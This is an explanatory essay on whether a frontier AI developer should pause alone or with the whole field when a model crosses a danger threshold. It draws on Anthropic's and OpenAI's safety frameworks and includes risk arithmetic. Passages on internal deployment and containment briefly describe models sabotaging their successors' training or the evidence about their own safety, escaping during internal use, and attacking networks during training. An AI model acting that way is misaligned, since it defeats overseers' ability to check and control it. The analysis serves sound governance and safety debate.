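# When an AI model crosses a danger threshold: should its developer pause alone, or should the whole field?

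## What a capability threshold is and what a pause can stop

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI model's developer must add safeguards or halt. Examples include the ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer networks, or do the work of AI researchers. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, set these thresholds and the safeguards linked to them in published policies called safety frameworks. These include the Responsible Scaling Policy from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Preparedness Framework from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

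Each framework covers one company's models, but several companies now build models of similar ability, so people in the field disagree about who should halt when a model crosses a threshold. The halt could be a unilateral pause, by one developer whatever the others do, or a field-wide pause, by all frontier developers through an agreement, a shared auditor or a law. Some want neither. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a stop infeasible and undesirable but wants all frontier developers to move more slowly.

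The idea of thresholds dates from early 2023. Chris Painter's *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025) says it was first formulated by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and where Painter directs policy. Anthropic published the first safety framework on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. California law now requires large developers to publish thresholds of this kind, and the European Union's code of practice asks its signatories for something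 similar.

### From a threat to a halt

Painter calls these policies "if-then commitments": if a model can do a certain thing, then the company must have certain protections in place. Suppose company A has nearly finished model M.

A's staff start with a threat model, a plausible path from M to serious harm. In this case, a person with basic training in biology and no expert help makes a known pathogen and releases it. The staff then name the ability that would make this possible. They could borrow wording from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). Its second tier for biological and chemical weapons begins where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.

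A then tests a copy of M that rarely refuses and has the best tools the testers can give it. An attacker may trick the public version into answering, or may steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and train the refusals away. In this invented example, beginners with M finish 9 of 20 planning tasks, and beginners with a search engine finish 3 of 20.

OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or prompts may draw out more. Some of its tests can help rule out a threshold but can't show that a model has reached it. When the company cannot rule out a threshold, it has treated the model as having crossed it. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A's safety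 committee reasons the same way about M and treats the threshold as crossed.

A does not have to stop anything yet, but its safety case has to change. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given activity with the model is acceptably safe. Until now, A could argue that M was not good enough at biology to matter. Now A has to grant that M has the ability and show that attackers cannot get at it. For that, A needs filters that block dangerous answers even when users try to trick them, monitoring for misuse, and security that keeps thieves away from the weights. A puts M on sale if these safeguards are ready, and otherwise halts until they are.

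Which activity A halts depends on which safeguard is missing. Weak filters are a reason to hold back the release, while weak security is a reason to stop training, because, as METR explains, thieves could take the weights of a model still in development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a similar distinction, calling for safeguards before deployment at its "High" level and also during development at its "Critical" level.

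The least secure step is deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had wide access to internal data, so a lack of information does not easily explain the difference. A company has a reason not to declare a crossing that would bring heavy burdens or a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, lists this incentive among Anthropic's own reasons for rewriting its policy in 2026. Companies can also declare a crossing early. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic declared its AI-research threshold met because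 of what it expected from future models.

### Five activities that a pause can cover

News reports tend to speak of "pausing" as if a company had one switch. It has at least five, and each stops something different.

| Activity | What a halt stops | What a halt leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the first long stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of text and other data | The arrival of a more capable successor | Every model that already exists, including the one that crossed |
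| Reinforcement learning, a later stage, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards success | New skill at long tasks, and harm that the model does while practising with real tools | Use of finished versions |
| Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it | Sabotage by the model, misuse by staff, and faster in-house research | Theft of the stored weights |
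| Public release through an app or a paid connection | Misuse by customers | All the risk inside the company |
| Publication of weights | Copies that anyone can alter and no one can recall | Misuse through the company's own hosted product |

The last two are easy to confuse, since both put a model in public hands. A company that hosts its model can later tighten the filters or withdraw the model. It can do neither with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, so it has to exercise any restraint before publication. Withholding the weights also does little to slow a developer's technical progress, unlike halting training.

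Reinforcement learning seems less contained within a company now that models practise on tasks that involve running code and using networks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause in which the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also barred frontier models in its research clusters from any run that could execute code or reach the internet, then cleared the workloads one at a time. Delaying the public launch would have had little effect on any of this work, because it all took place inside the company.

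Outsiders see less of internal deployment than of any other activity. A company can announce that it is withholding a model while thousands of copies write its software. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) places the near-term danger of sabotage mainly in models that AI companies use heavily inside the company and that could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. California requires large developers to send the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

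None of the five halts protects weights already stored on a server. That requires security or deletion, and Anthropic's 2025 policy listed deletion as a last resort.

### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the weakest link

A developer can describe the danger of its model in two ways. Absolute risk is the danger that remains after the developer's own safeguards. Marginal risk is the danger the model adds to a world where rivals have similar models. Anthropic describes a marginal argument as one in which its systems look less risky "when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The company commits to acknowledging significant absolute risk even where its marginal contribution is small. If a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve.

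Much depends on the word "unavoidably". The models of a rival, B, are unavoidable from A's point of view, but not from that of a government that could stop both companies. A itself has some influence over them if its progress makes B hurry. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

"Marginal" can also confusingly mean the difference between a world with AI and a world without it. Painter reports that companies often use this comparison when they ask whether a test shows any help beyond what a search engine gives. Thresholds often use a fixed baseline of roughly this kind. OpenAI's is the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold on novel weapons uses the best models of 2023. The fixed date matters because, if the baseline moved whenever a rival caught up, the second company to build a dangerous model could claim it hadn't crossed the threshold.

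The arithmetic shows why the two kinds of risk differ. Let R be the chance of a catastrophe in a given year. A's marginal risk is R with A's model in the world minus R without it, assuming everyone else carries on as before.

Now suppose three developers, A, B and C, offer models that are equally helpful to a would-be poisoner and have equally poor filters, and that R is 10%. The poisoner needs only one model, so if A withdraws, he uses B's and R stays at 10%. A's marginal risk is therefore zero, and so are B's and C's by the same calculation. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, yet R would fall to zero if all three withdrew.

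If the danger is instead an accident during training, suppose each of the three developers has a separate 2% chance per year that a model in training breaks out and does serious damage. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If A pauses, it falls to 1 − 0.98², or about 4.0%. A can therefore cut the combined risk by nearly 2 percentage points even if B and C continue.

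The poisoner is an example of weakest-link risk, which depends mainly on the least careful developer rather than the average one. Better filters at A do little while B's are poor, because a determined attacker will look for the model that is easiest to misuse. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to competition during a pause, predicting that if one company stopped while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The training accident is not a weakest-link risk, because each company's carelessness adds to the total risk.

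Neither calculation fully describes real dangers. Some attackers will give up when the product they know blocks their requests. B also cannot be the weakest link until it has a model with the ability in question, which could happen next month or in two years.

### Four questions to ask of any dangerous ability

Whether A should stop alone turns largely on four questions, and the answers can differ from one ability to the next.

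1. **Does the harm arise inside the developer or through outside users?** If M might cause damage while A trains or uses it, A controls the source. If the damage comes through customers, A controls only one of the places where an attacker might look. Theft falls in between, because the attacker is an outsider and the weak security is A's own.

2. **How soon will rivals have the same ability?** The time by which one developer reaches an ability before the next is its lead. During that time A is the only link in the chain, strong or weak, and a halt by A keeps the ability out of circulation. Theft of M's weights, or their publication, would end that period at once.

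3. **Does one developer's restraint remove the danger or leave it standing?** This is the difference between the accident and the poisoner. The answer depends on what people would do if A said no, and on whether B's safeguards are better or worse than A's.

4. **Does a halt cost the developer a lead that it cannot regain?** A delayed launch costs revenue, but training can go on behind it. A halt to training costs time at the frontier. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though a company can probably make up a two-week stop. An open-ended one is another matter, particularly if the ability in question is AI research itself and rivals use it to pull away.

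The second and fourth questions are in tension because a long lead over competitors makes it useful for a developer to pause alone, but pausing training uses up that lead.

M's danger comes through outside users. Suppose B is six months behind A and has poor filters, and A needs four months to build good ones. If A delays M's release for those four months and keeps its weights secure, beginners get no such help from any frontier model during the delay. A loses four months of sales but, because its training continues, little or none of its technical lead. Two months later, B releases its own model with the poor filters, and the danger A held off arrives anyway unless someone has used the six months to fix B's filters or prepare for an attack. If B had reached the ability first, A's four-month delay would have done almost nothing to stop a determined poisoner.

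If M instead tried to break into other companies' systems during reinforcement learning, halting that training would protect those companies from M immediately, even if B were already ahead.

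## The view that a developer must stop whatever its rivals do

Some people hold that a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold must halt until its safeguards are ready, even if every rival carries on. In their view, company A can't justify releasing its model, or continuing to train it, by pointing out that company B has one just as dangerous. They may also want B to stop, but they think A must stop without waiting for B.

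Among frontier developers, Anthropic came close to adopting this rule in 2023, and its retreat from it has shaped the argument since.

### Anthropic's promise, 2023 to 2025

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous organisms. Each level had its own safeguards for storing and using a model. The company promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them before it could meet the safety procedures. "Scaling" covered better training methods as well as more computing power.

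Anthropic planned to test a model every three months and each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in method. Anthropic aimed to set the tests so that a model would fail them at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Since four is less than six, a model that narrowly passed one test should fail the next before becoming dangerous.

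If a test raised an alarm and the next level's storage safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to stop training while staff checked whether the alarm was false. If it was real, training could not resume until the company had defined the next level and put those safeguards in place. If the model had already overshot the threshold, staff would lock down the weights at once, and executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

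In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it would measure risk against a world without other companies' language models, because if those models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency where AI would help in the defence, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary commercial competitor doesn't fit that description. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting its measures "unilaterally" and called the promise to pause perhaps their most notable aspect.

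In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If the company could not yet protect one model's weights to the required standard, it had to pause the training of any other model that became as capable. But a new kind of exception, set out in a footnote, let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including its own part in it, and press the US government to regulate.

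That footnote made the promise a competitor-contingent commitment, one that holds only if rivals are in a stated position. The pause commitment had therefore already become conditional when Anthropic replaced it in February 2026.

### What OpenAI requires at its Critical level

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed further development of a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, which ruled out models still rated "critical". Under the April 2025 version, staff must "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

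OpenAI applies that instruction in three fields. In biology and chemistry, it covers a model that could help an expert develop a new threat comparable to the worst known agents, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement. In cybersecurity, it covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. In AI research, it covers a model that is a superhuman research agent, or that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

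Read literally, the instruction would let OpenAI end the halt once it had written down what adequate safeguards would be. The framework mostly corrects this weakness by separately requiring safeguards during development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards meet that standard, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee.

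In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it already had evidence that Astra might have reached that level.

OpenAI may also relax its requirements in response to a rival, though under narrower conditions than Anthropic's policy used to set. It must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards; a forecast is not enough. It may then relax its own requirements only if doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, it announces the change, and its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's.

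### Responsibility for one's own model

If a model helps someone poison a city, its developer will have built it and sold it knowing what it could do. This is true even if a rival sells a similar model. Most people would not excuse a pharmacist who sold poison to a man who had said he planned to use it on someone, even if the shop next door would have sold it to him.

The excuse would also leave nobody responsible for the deaths in the earlier example of the poisoner. If a marginal risk of zero excuses A, it excuses B and C as well, even though all three made the deaths possible. Anthropic's 2023 footnote on rivals' models guards against this.

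An opponent can answer that stopping keeps A blameless but doesn't save the victims if the poisoner goes to B instead. A might even do more good by staying in business with better filters than B's.

This reply doesn't refute the argument, but the argument proves less than its supporters would like. A has a reason not to supply the poisoner even when refusing saves no one. It is a question in moral philosophy how much that reason weighs against the lives A might save by carrying on, and people who judge actions purely by their results will give it little weight. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR devise these policies in 2023 and later worked on Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, opposes promising in advance to pause alone. But he accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, and not only because of its consequences.

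### Accidents inside the company

The case for pausing alone is easier to make when a model can do harm without being released. In 2023 Anthropic recognised that merely possessing a powerful model creates "containment risks". Its two examples were theft of the model and the model's escape during internal use. Rivals matter much less to the risk of escape than to the risk of theft, since a thief who fails to steal one developer's model can try another's. By August 2026 OpenAI was citing the growing risk of developing and testing models internally as a reason to slow its own work.

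The best reply to this view is that a pause changes what rivals do. If one developer stops, its rivals may see a chance to overtake it and cut corners to do so.

In the earlier example, each of three developers ran a 2% yearly chance of a serious training accident. If A halts and B and C start to hurry, the chance of at least one accident would stay the same only if each rival's yearly chance rose to x, where 1 − (1 − x)² = 1 − 0.98³. This gives an x of just under 3%, about one and a half times the original chance. If A is ahead and its more capable model carries a 4% chance, the rivals' chances would have to roughly double to cancel the benefit of A's halt.

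Increases of that size are possible in a frantic race, but anyone who wants to excuse A from stopping has to show that they are likely. A halt of a few weeks hardly seems long enough to cause them.

This is the strongest argument for a lone halt, but A's halt removes A's share of the danger only while it lasts, unless staff use it to repair whatever went wrong. The halt may be short if the repair requires a better sandbox (a sealed environment for running untrusted code). If it requires solving an open research problem, the halt has no clear end, and the downsides of stopping become much harder to dismiss.

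### Promises with an exit for rivals

Defenders of an unconditional duty to pause distrust commitments that depend on what competitors do, because these are likely to give way when they are most needed. A developer two years ahead loses little by pausing and hardly needs a promise to bind it. If a rival is only a month behind, the developer could lose its position by pausing, but an exception for competition is likely to release it from its promise.

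Suppose developers A and B both adopt Anthropic's 2025 footnote. Each is close to a threshold, and neither has finished its safeguards. A lowers its requirements because B is about to cross, and B does the same because A is. Both have followed their policies, but neither has stopped. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's would prevent the two from undercutting each other, but the least careful company could still lower the standard to just above its own.

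This is a sound criticism of exits but a poor argument for relying on unconditional promises instead, since a company can rewrite those too, as Anthropic did. Karnofsky points out that METR's original proposal in 2023 recommended some flexibility if others rushed ahead. A company using that flexibility would have had to tell its staff, its board and the state that its scaling was no longer safe. An exit that requires a public admission might restrain a company longer than a promise it quietly edits, although no developer has yet tested this.

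### A costly halt as evidence

AI companies have commercial reasons to describe their products as powerful, so officials may discount their warnings. A company that gives up revenue is harder to dismiss, because an unworried company would rarely do so.

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10% chance that frontier models are dangerous enough to need a new law. She believes companies would issue warnings 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% if it were not, so hearing a warning should raise her estimate only to about 14%. She also believes a company would halt 50% of the time if the danger were real and 5% if it were not, so seeing a halt should raise her estimate from 10% to about 53%.

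Karnofsky expects the opposite result in practice. In February 2026 he argued that a company that paused alone to raise the alarm would look deluded, while its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. Some developers close behind the frontier would treat the pause as an opportunity. He adds that the leader in a race is often the most credible party to propose a draw, and a company that has fallen behind can no longer do so from a position of strength. In the senator example, if she thinks A is so alarmist that it would halt 40% of the time when there was no danger, its halt moves her estimate only to about 12%, less than a warning would.

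Anthropic's experience gives him some support. Anthropic (2026) had hoped that a crossed threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its test results left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The company concluded that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for others to act.

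This evidence is about thresholds and bears only indirectly on halts. Anthropic turned on its stronger safeguards in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost and kept its business running, so it didn't send the expensive signal the argument relies on. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI and a critic of the 2026 change, also complains that the company's leaders have rarely described the danger in public with the urgency their reasoning implies. The signalling argument could still be right. It is strongest when a company can show outsiders what frightened it, as it could after a model had broken into someone's network, and weakest when it can report only that it couldn't rule out a danger. Karnofsky made his forecast several months before OpenAI's pauses of that summer.

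### Rules fixed in advance

The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold may lose money and standing if it has. If they judge each launch on its merits, they can usually find a reason to go ahead. A rule written two years earlier, before anyone knew whose launch it would stop, gives them less discretion.

Anthropic says its old policy created this kind of pressure. To meet its own standard, the company built filters, called classifiers, that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something very like the policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. Both accounts come from inside the company. Some other companies built similar filters, so part of the progress might have happened anyway.

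Even so, Karnofsky considers rigid advance commitments a mistake, and says he does not think promises to pause unilaterally were ever a good idea. He distinguishes hard goals, such as the biological filters, from goals that are out of reach. He thinks the company could not protect model weights from the best-equipped state spies in the time available without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the highest standard of weight security "currently not possible".

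Defenders of the old promise have a good reply. Anthropic warned in 2023 that meeting the higher levels might take "research or technical breakthroughs", and it promised to pause knowing this. The promise was meant for cases where the safeguards could not keep up. If a developer can drop the rule whenever safeguards prove too difficult, the rule protects people only from the dangers that are easiest to fix.

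Karnofsky's objection about incentives is harder to answer. The heavier the penalty for crossing a threshold, the less a company wants to declare a crossing, so the motivated reasoning shifts from whether to stop to whether anyone has crossed the threshold. But dropping the penalty has not removed the problem, since METR and Anthropic disagreed about the mid-July models months after the old pause commitment had ended.

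He also doubts that anyone can specify in advance when a lone pause would help, because that depends heavily on the politics at the time and the evidence the company can show. He argues that when a company first believes its model is dangerous, it is unlikely to be able to convince others yet. He keeps a private document describing the circumstances that he thinks would call for a pause. The document may be useful to him, but outsiders can't use it to hold the company to account because it is unpublished.

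A fixed rule seems to work where a company can name the safeguards beforehand and has a realistic chance of building them. Anthropic left its later levels largely undefined, so it never had much of a rule to follow for the most dangerous models.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when deciding whether to work for or support the company. He accepts that it may have had good reasons, and he credits it for announcing the change before it needed to use it. But he thinks a company that withdraws a promise should face consequences, and that outsiders should now read Anthropic's "commitments" as statements of intent. He expects the episode to make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another in future agreements.

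Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, responds differently. He says he never believed in the policy at all, so he has no reason to feel betrayed. He asks other people to stop being surprised each time a cynical forecast about such promises comes true. One reader looked for a written version of his forecast and couldn't find one, but someone who attended a 2024 event recalls him making predictions of this kind to more than thirty people.

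Anthropic's defenders can point out that the 2023 policy always allowed amendments with board approval. Karnofsky adds that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, and regrets that the original text gave such a strong impression of one. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had publicly defended the policy, says he claimed only that it made clear where the lines were, not that they would never move. But Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees told him that the policy bound the company.

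The wording of the 2023 promise favours the critics. Anthropic also told readers to expect mostly incremental amendments, such as a new safety level or modified tests. Few readers would have thought that included removing the pause.

None of this shows that a developer would be right to pause alone. Mowshowitz himself notes that almost nobody wants Anthropic to carry out a senseless pause just because it once said it would. The company also made the change before it reached the levels whose requirements it considered unworkable, so the critics are objecting that it withdrew a promise, not that it failed to pause when those levels required it.

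Karnofsky's remaining defence is candour. He does not believe any frontier developer would have paused for long because of such a policy, and he thinks regulators are better off knowing that. If he is right, A may still have a duty to stop, but its written promise gives B or a government very little reason to expect that it will.

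## The view that stopping alone can leave the world less safe

When one developer pauses, its rivals may respond in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic adopted this reasoning in February 2026, when it replaced its promise to pause with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic argues that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, so a promise about one company's models cannot keep it low. It also expects that if careful developers stopped alone, they would lose their ability to do safety research and the least careful developers would set the pace.

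People who hold this view can agree that the model in question is dangerous. They doubt that halting it alone would make anyone safer.

If company A pauses alone, company B may be tempted to cut corners, but the pause could also add to the danger more slowly. Customers, investors and researchers might move to B, which could then afford to train larger models. A would also fall behind on research that requires the most capable models, and governments might stop asking for its advice. B could shorten a test within days, but A's research and influence would probably take months or years to decline, so that decline matters little for a pause of a few weeks.

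Anthropic cited its ambiguous test results, the difficulty of the later safeguards, and a political climate hostile to regulation. It could have technically kept its promise by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but decided this would defeat the purpose. Amodei worries about governments as well as companies. One of his reasons for opposing a stop is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

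### What Anthropic plans for itself and what it asks of everyone

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, lists both side by side for each capability threshold, and the two lists differ more for more dangerous capabilities.

For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep its present filters and security, which it expects to meet the standard it recommends to the industry. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of request. But it recommends that the industry go further, with safeguards that even a well-funded team could not reliably defeat. Such safeguards would probably require RAND's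 Security Level 4, which GovAI describes as protection against theft by state-level attackers.

Anthropic's own plans differ most from its industry recommendations for models that automate AI research. The company plans ambitious security research, close study of its models' behaviour, and complete records of its critical development work. AI systems would search those records for suspicious conduct by staff or other models. The industry recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that their models don't make any user, even one backed by a leading state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument must also cover insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the models themselves have dangerous goals. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that level of safety on its own.

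GovAI points out that Anthropic has reversed its starting point. It used to begin with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not have equivalent ones. It now begins with lighter safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Under the recommendations, a developer in a credible industry-wide safety regime would have to protect its model weights from attackers outside the regime, but not from other members. A developer acting alone has to defend against everyone. An agreement could therefore make the same level of safety easier to reach, which helps explain why Anthropic wants collective action.

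### When Anthropic promises to wait

Appendix A of the policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The two that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must have a strong argument, in line with its recommendations to the industry, that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

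**Competitors have strong safety measures.** This commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If even one of them is careless, the commitment does not apply. When it does apply, Anthropic must delay development and deployment as needed until, as far as it can judge, its overall reduction of risk matches or exceeds that of those competitors.

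General upleveling applies to models at any level. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard against the risks Anthropic prioritises, and could adopt one as good at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so. It will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

If Anthropic and a careless rival reached the automated-research threshold within weeks of each other, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and the rival would have no strong safety argument. This fits Anthropic's reasoning, since it thinks halting alone could backfire in this kind of race. It also means the company has promised least for what may be the most dangerous situation. Neither promise covers a model that can break into well-defended networks but cannot automate AI research, however far ahead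 Anthropic is.

Anthropic may still pause in these cases. In the appendix, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where none of the three commitments applies. It clarified this in April 2026, after readers found the original wording unclear, and said it had always been free to pause. Amodei also writes that the company would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. These statements leave the decision to Anthropic, so outsiders cannot use them to show that the company has to stop.

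If Anthropic goes ahead when the industry-wide risk is high, and relies partly on the argument that its models add little to that risk, it must justify this in a published risk report. In the report, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and set out any benefits of continuing. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

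Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met in November 2026, but it is unclear whether its commitment for when it is in the lead is already in force. That commitment applies only if a highly capable model exists or is imminent. Zinner reports that the company did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, and that it was still "evaluating the implications". In its filing to investors, the company did not say which future models it had in mind or when they would arrive, so the filing alone does not establish whether the commitment applies.

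### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind plan for a careless rival

OpenAI's 2025 framework addresses the same worry from the opposite starting point. Strict requirements apply by default, and OpenAI may relax them only after confirming that a rival has been careless.

The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies matters most when nobody knows what a rival has built. Suppose company C may have a highly capable model that it uses only in secret. OpenAI's requirements would stay at full strength because it could not confirm that the model exists. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, since it could not rule the model out and so would lack clear evidence that it was ahead.

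Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, defends this choice by arguing that it is hard to learn what safeguards competitors have or how capable their unreleased models are. If Anthropic promised to pause unless it had positive evidence about its rivals, it could be forced into a very damaging halt that nobody thought good for the company or the world. He regards the appendix mainly as a signal of intentions, and expects it to do little good or harm as written. But he thinks such promises could discourage a race to the bottom if every company tried to show the others how safe its models were.

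Google DeepMind took a position closer to Anthropic's in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry because they would protect society only if all relevant developers used them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### An example with two developers

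To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that over the next year developer A's models have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and developer B's, independently, have a 6% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.96 × 0.94), or about 9.8%. If halting removed the risk from A's models, it would leave the world less safe only if it also raised the risk from B's models above 9.8%.

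Now suppose A pauses for a year. Its own risk falls to 1% rather than zero, because thieves could still steal its stored weights. B wins some of A's customers and rushes its next model, which raises B's risk.

| Invented case | A's risk | B's risk | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody halts | 4% | 6% | 9.8% |
| A halts and B hurries a little | 1% | 8% | 8.9% |
| A halts and B hurries a lot | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |

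A's halt makes the world safer if B's risk rises to 8% and more dangerous if it rises to 10%, with the break-even point just under 9%. When the probabilities are small, a lone halt lowers the total risk if it removes more risk from A than the rivals' response adds. Here the halt removes 3 percentage points from A, so B's response has to add nearly 3 to cancel the benefit.

The result also depends on how careful A already was. If A's risk had started at 2%, halting would remove only 1 point, and B's risk would need to rise only from 6% to about 7% to cancel that gain. If B halted instead, and its risk fell from 6% to 1%, A's would have to more than double, from 4% to nearly 9%. The argument against pausing alone is therefore much stronger for careful developers than for careless ones, but each company may believe that it is the careful one.

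The case for stopping alone is even weaker for a weakest-link risk such as the poisoner. A's halt removes almost none of the risk, so even a small response from B makes the world less safe overall.

The example covers only one year, but B's response might outlast A's halt. Suppose B's risk rises only to 8% but stays there after A returns at its old 4%. The halt lowers the risk in the first year, but the chance of a catastrophe over two years is about 19.6%, compared with 18.6% if A had never stopped. If A uses the halt to make repairs and returns at 2%, the two-year figure drops to about 17.9%, so whether the halt was worthwhile can depend on how A used the time.

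Real developers do not know any of these numbers, but the example shows that a lone halt is not harmful merely because rivals carry on. If B carries on exactly as before, A's halt lowers the combined risk from 9.8% to about 6.9%. To show that the halt does harm, A has to argue that B will become more dangerous because A stopped, or that A's absence will do damage in some other way.

### Who decides whether a lead is significant

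Anthropic decides whether its own lead is significant, and its policy does not specify a lead in weeks or months. The policy also requires stronger evidence to start a delay than to end one. The commitment to delay begins only when Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, but it can end when Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant.

A delay in development also uses up the lead that justifies it. Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead of its rivals and considers a lead of under two months insignificant. If the rivals keep working at their usual speed, Anthropic can delay for three months. If the safety work takes four, its promise to delay lapses a month before the work is finished, whether or not the rivals have good protections.

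Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Outsiders know even less, partly because developers are competing. According to Zinner, METR could not publish the company's forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the secrecy hides some of the evidence readers would need to judge how soon the commitment might apply.

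Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from late 2026, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model. Anthropic's own documents are the only evidence of the original start date, and Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough safety work to start.

Independent reviewers could reduce this problem, especially if they had access to several companies and could compare them. Anthropic says that third parties should probably decide which developers have to make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. Until someone has that role, a company that wants to keep going decides for itself whether its promise requires it to stop.

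### What happens if every developer reasons this way

Suppose A and B each believe that the other would exploit a halt. A calculates that stopping alone would raise the combined risk from 9.8% to 10.9%, and B reaches a similar conclusion about itself. Both carry on, and the risk stays at 9.8%. If both had stopped, each would have had a risk of 1% and the combined risk would have been about 2%. Although both calculated correctly, the risk is nearly five times what it would have been if they had both stopped.

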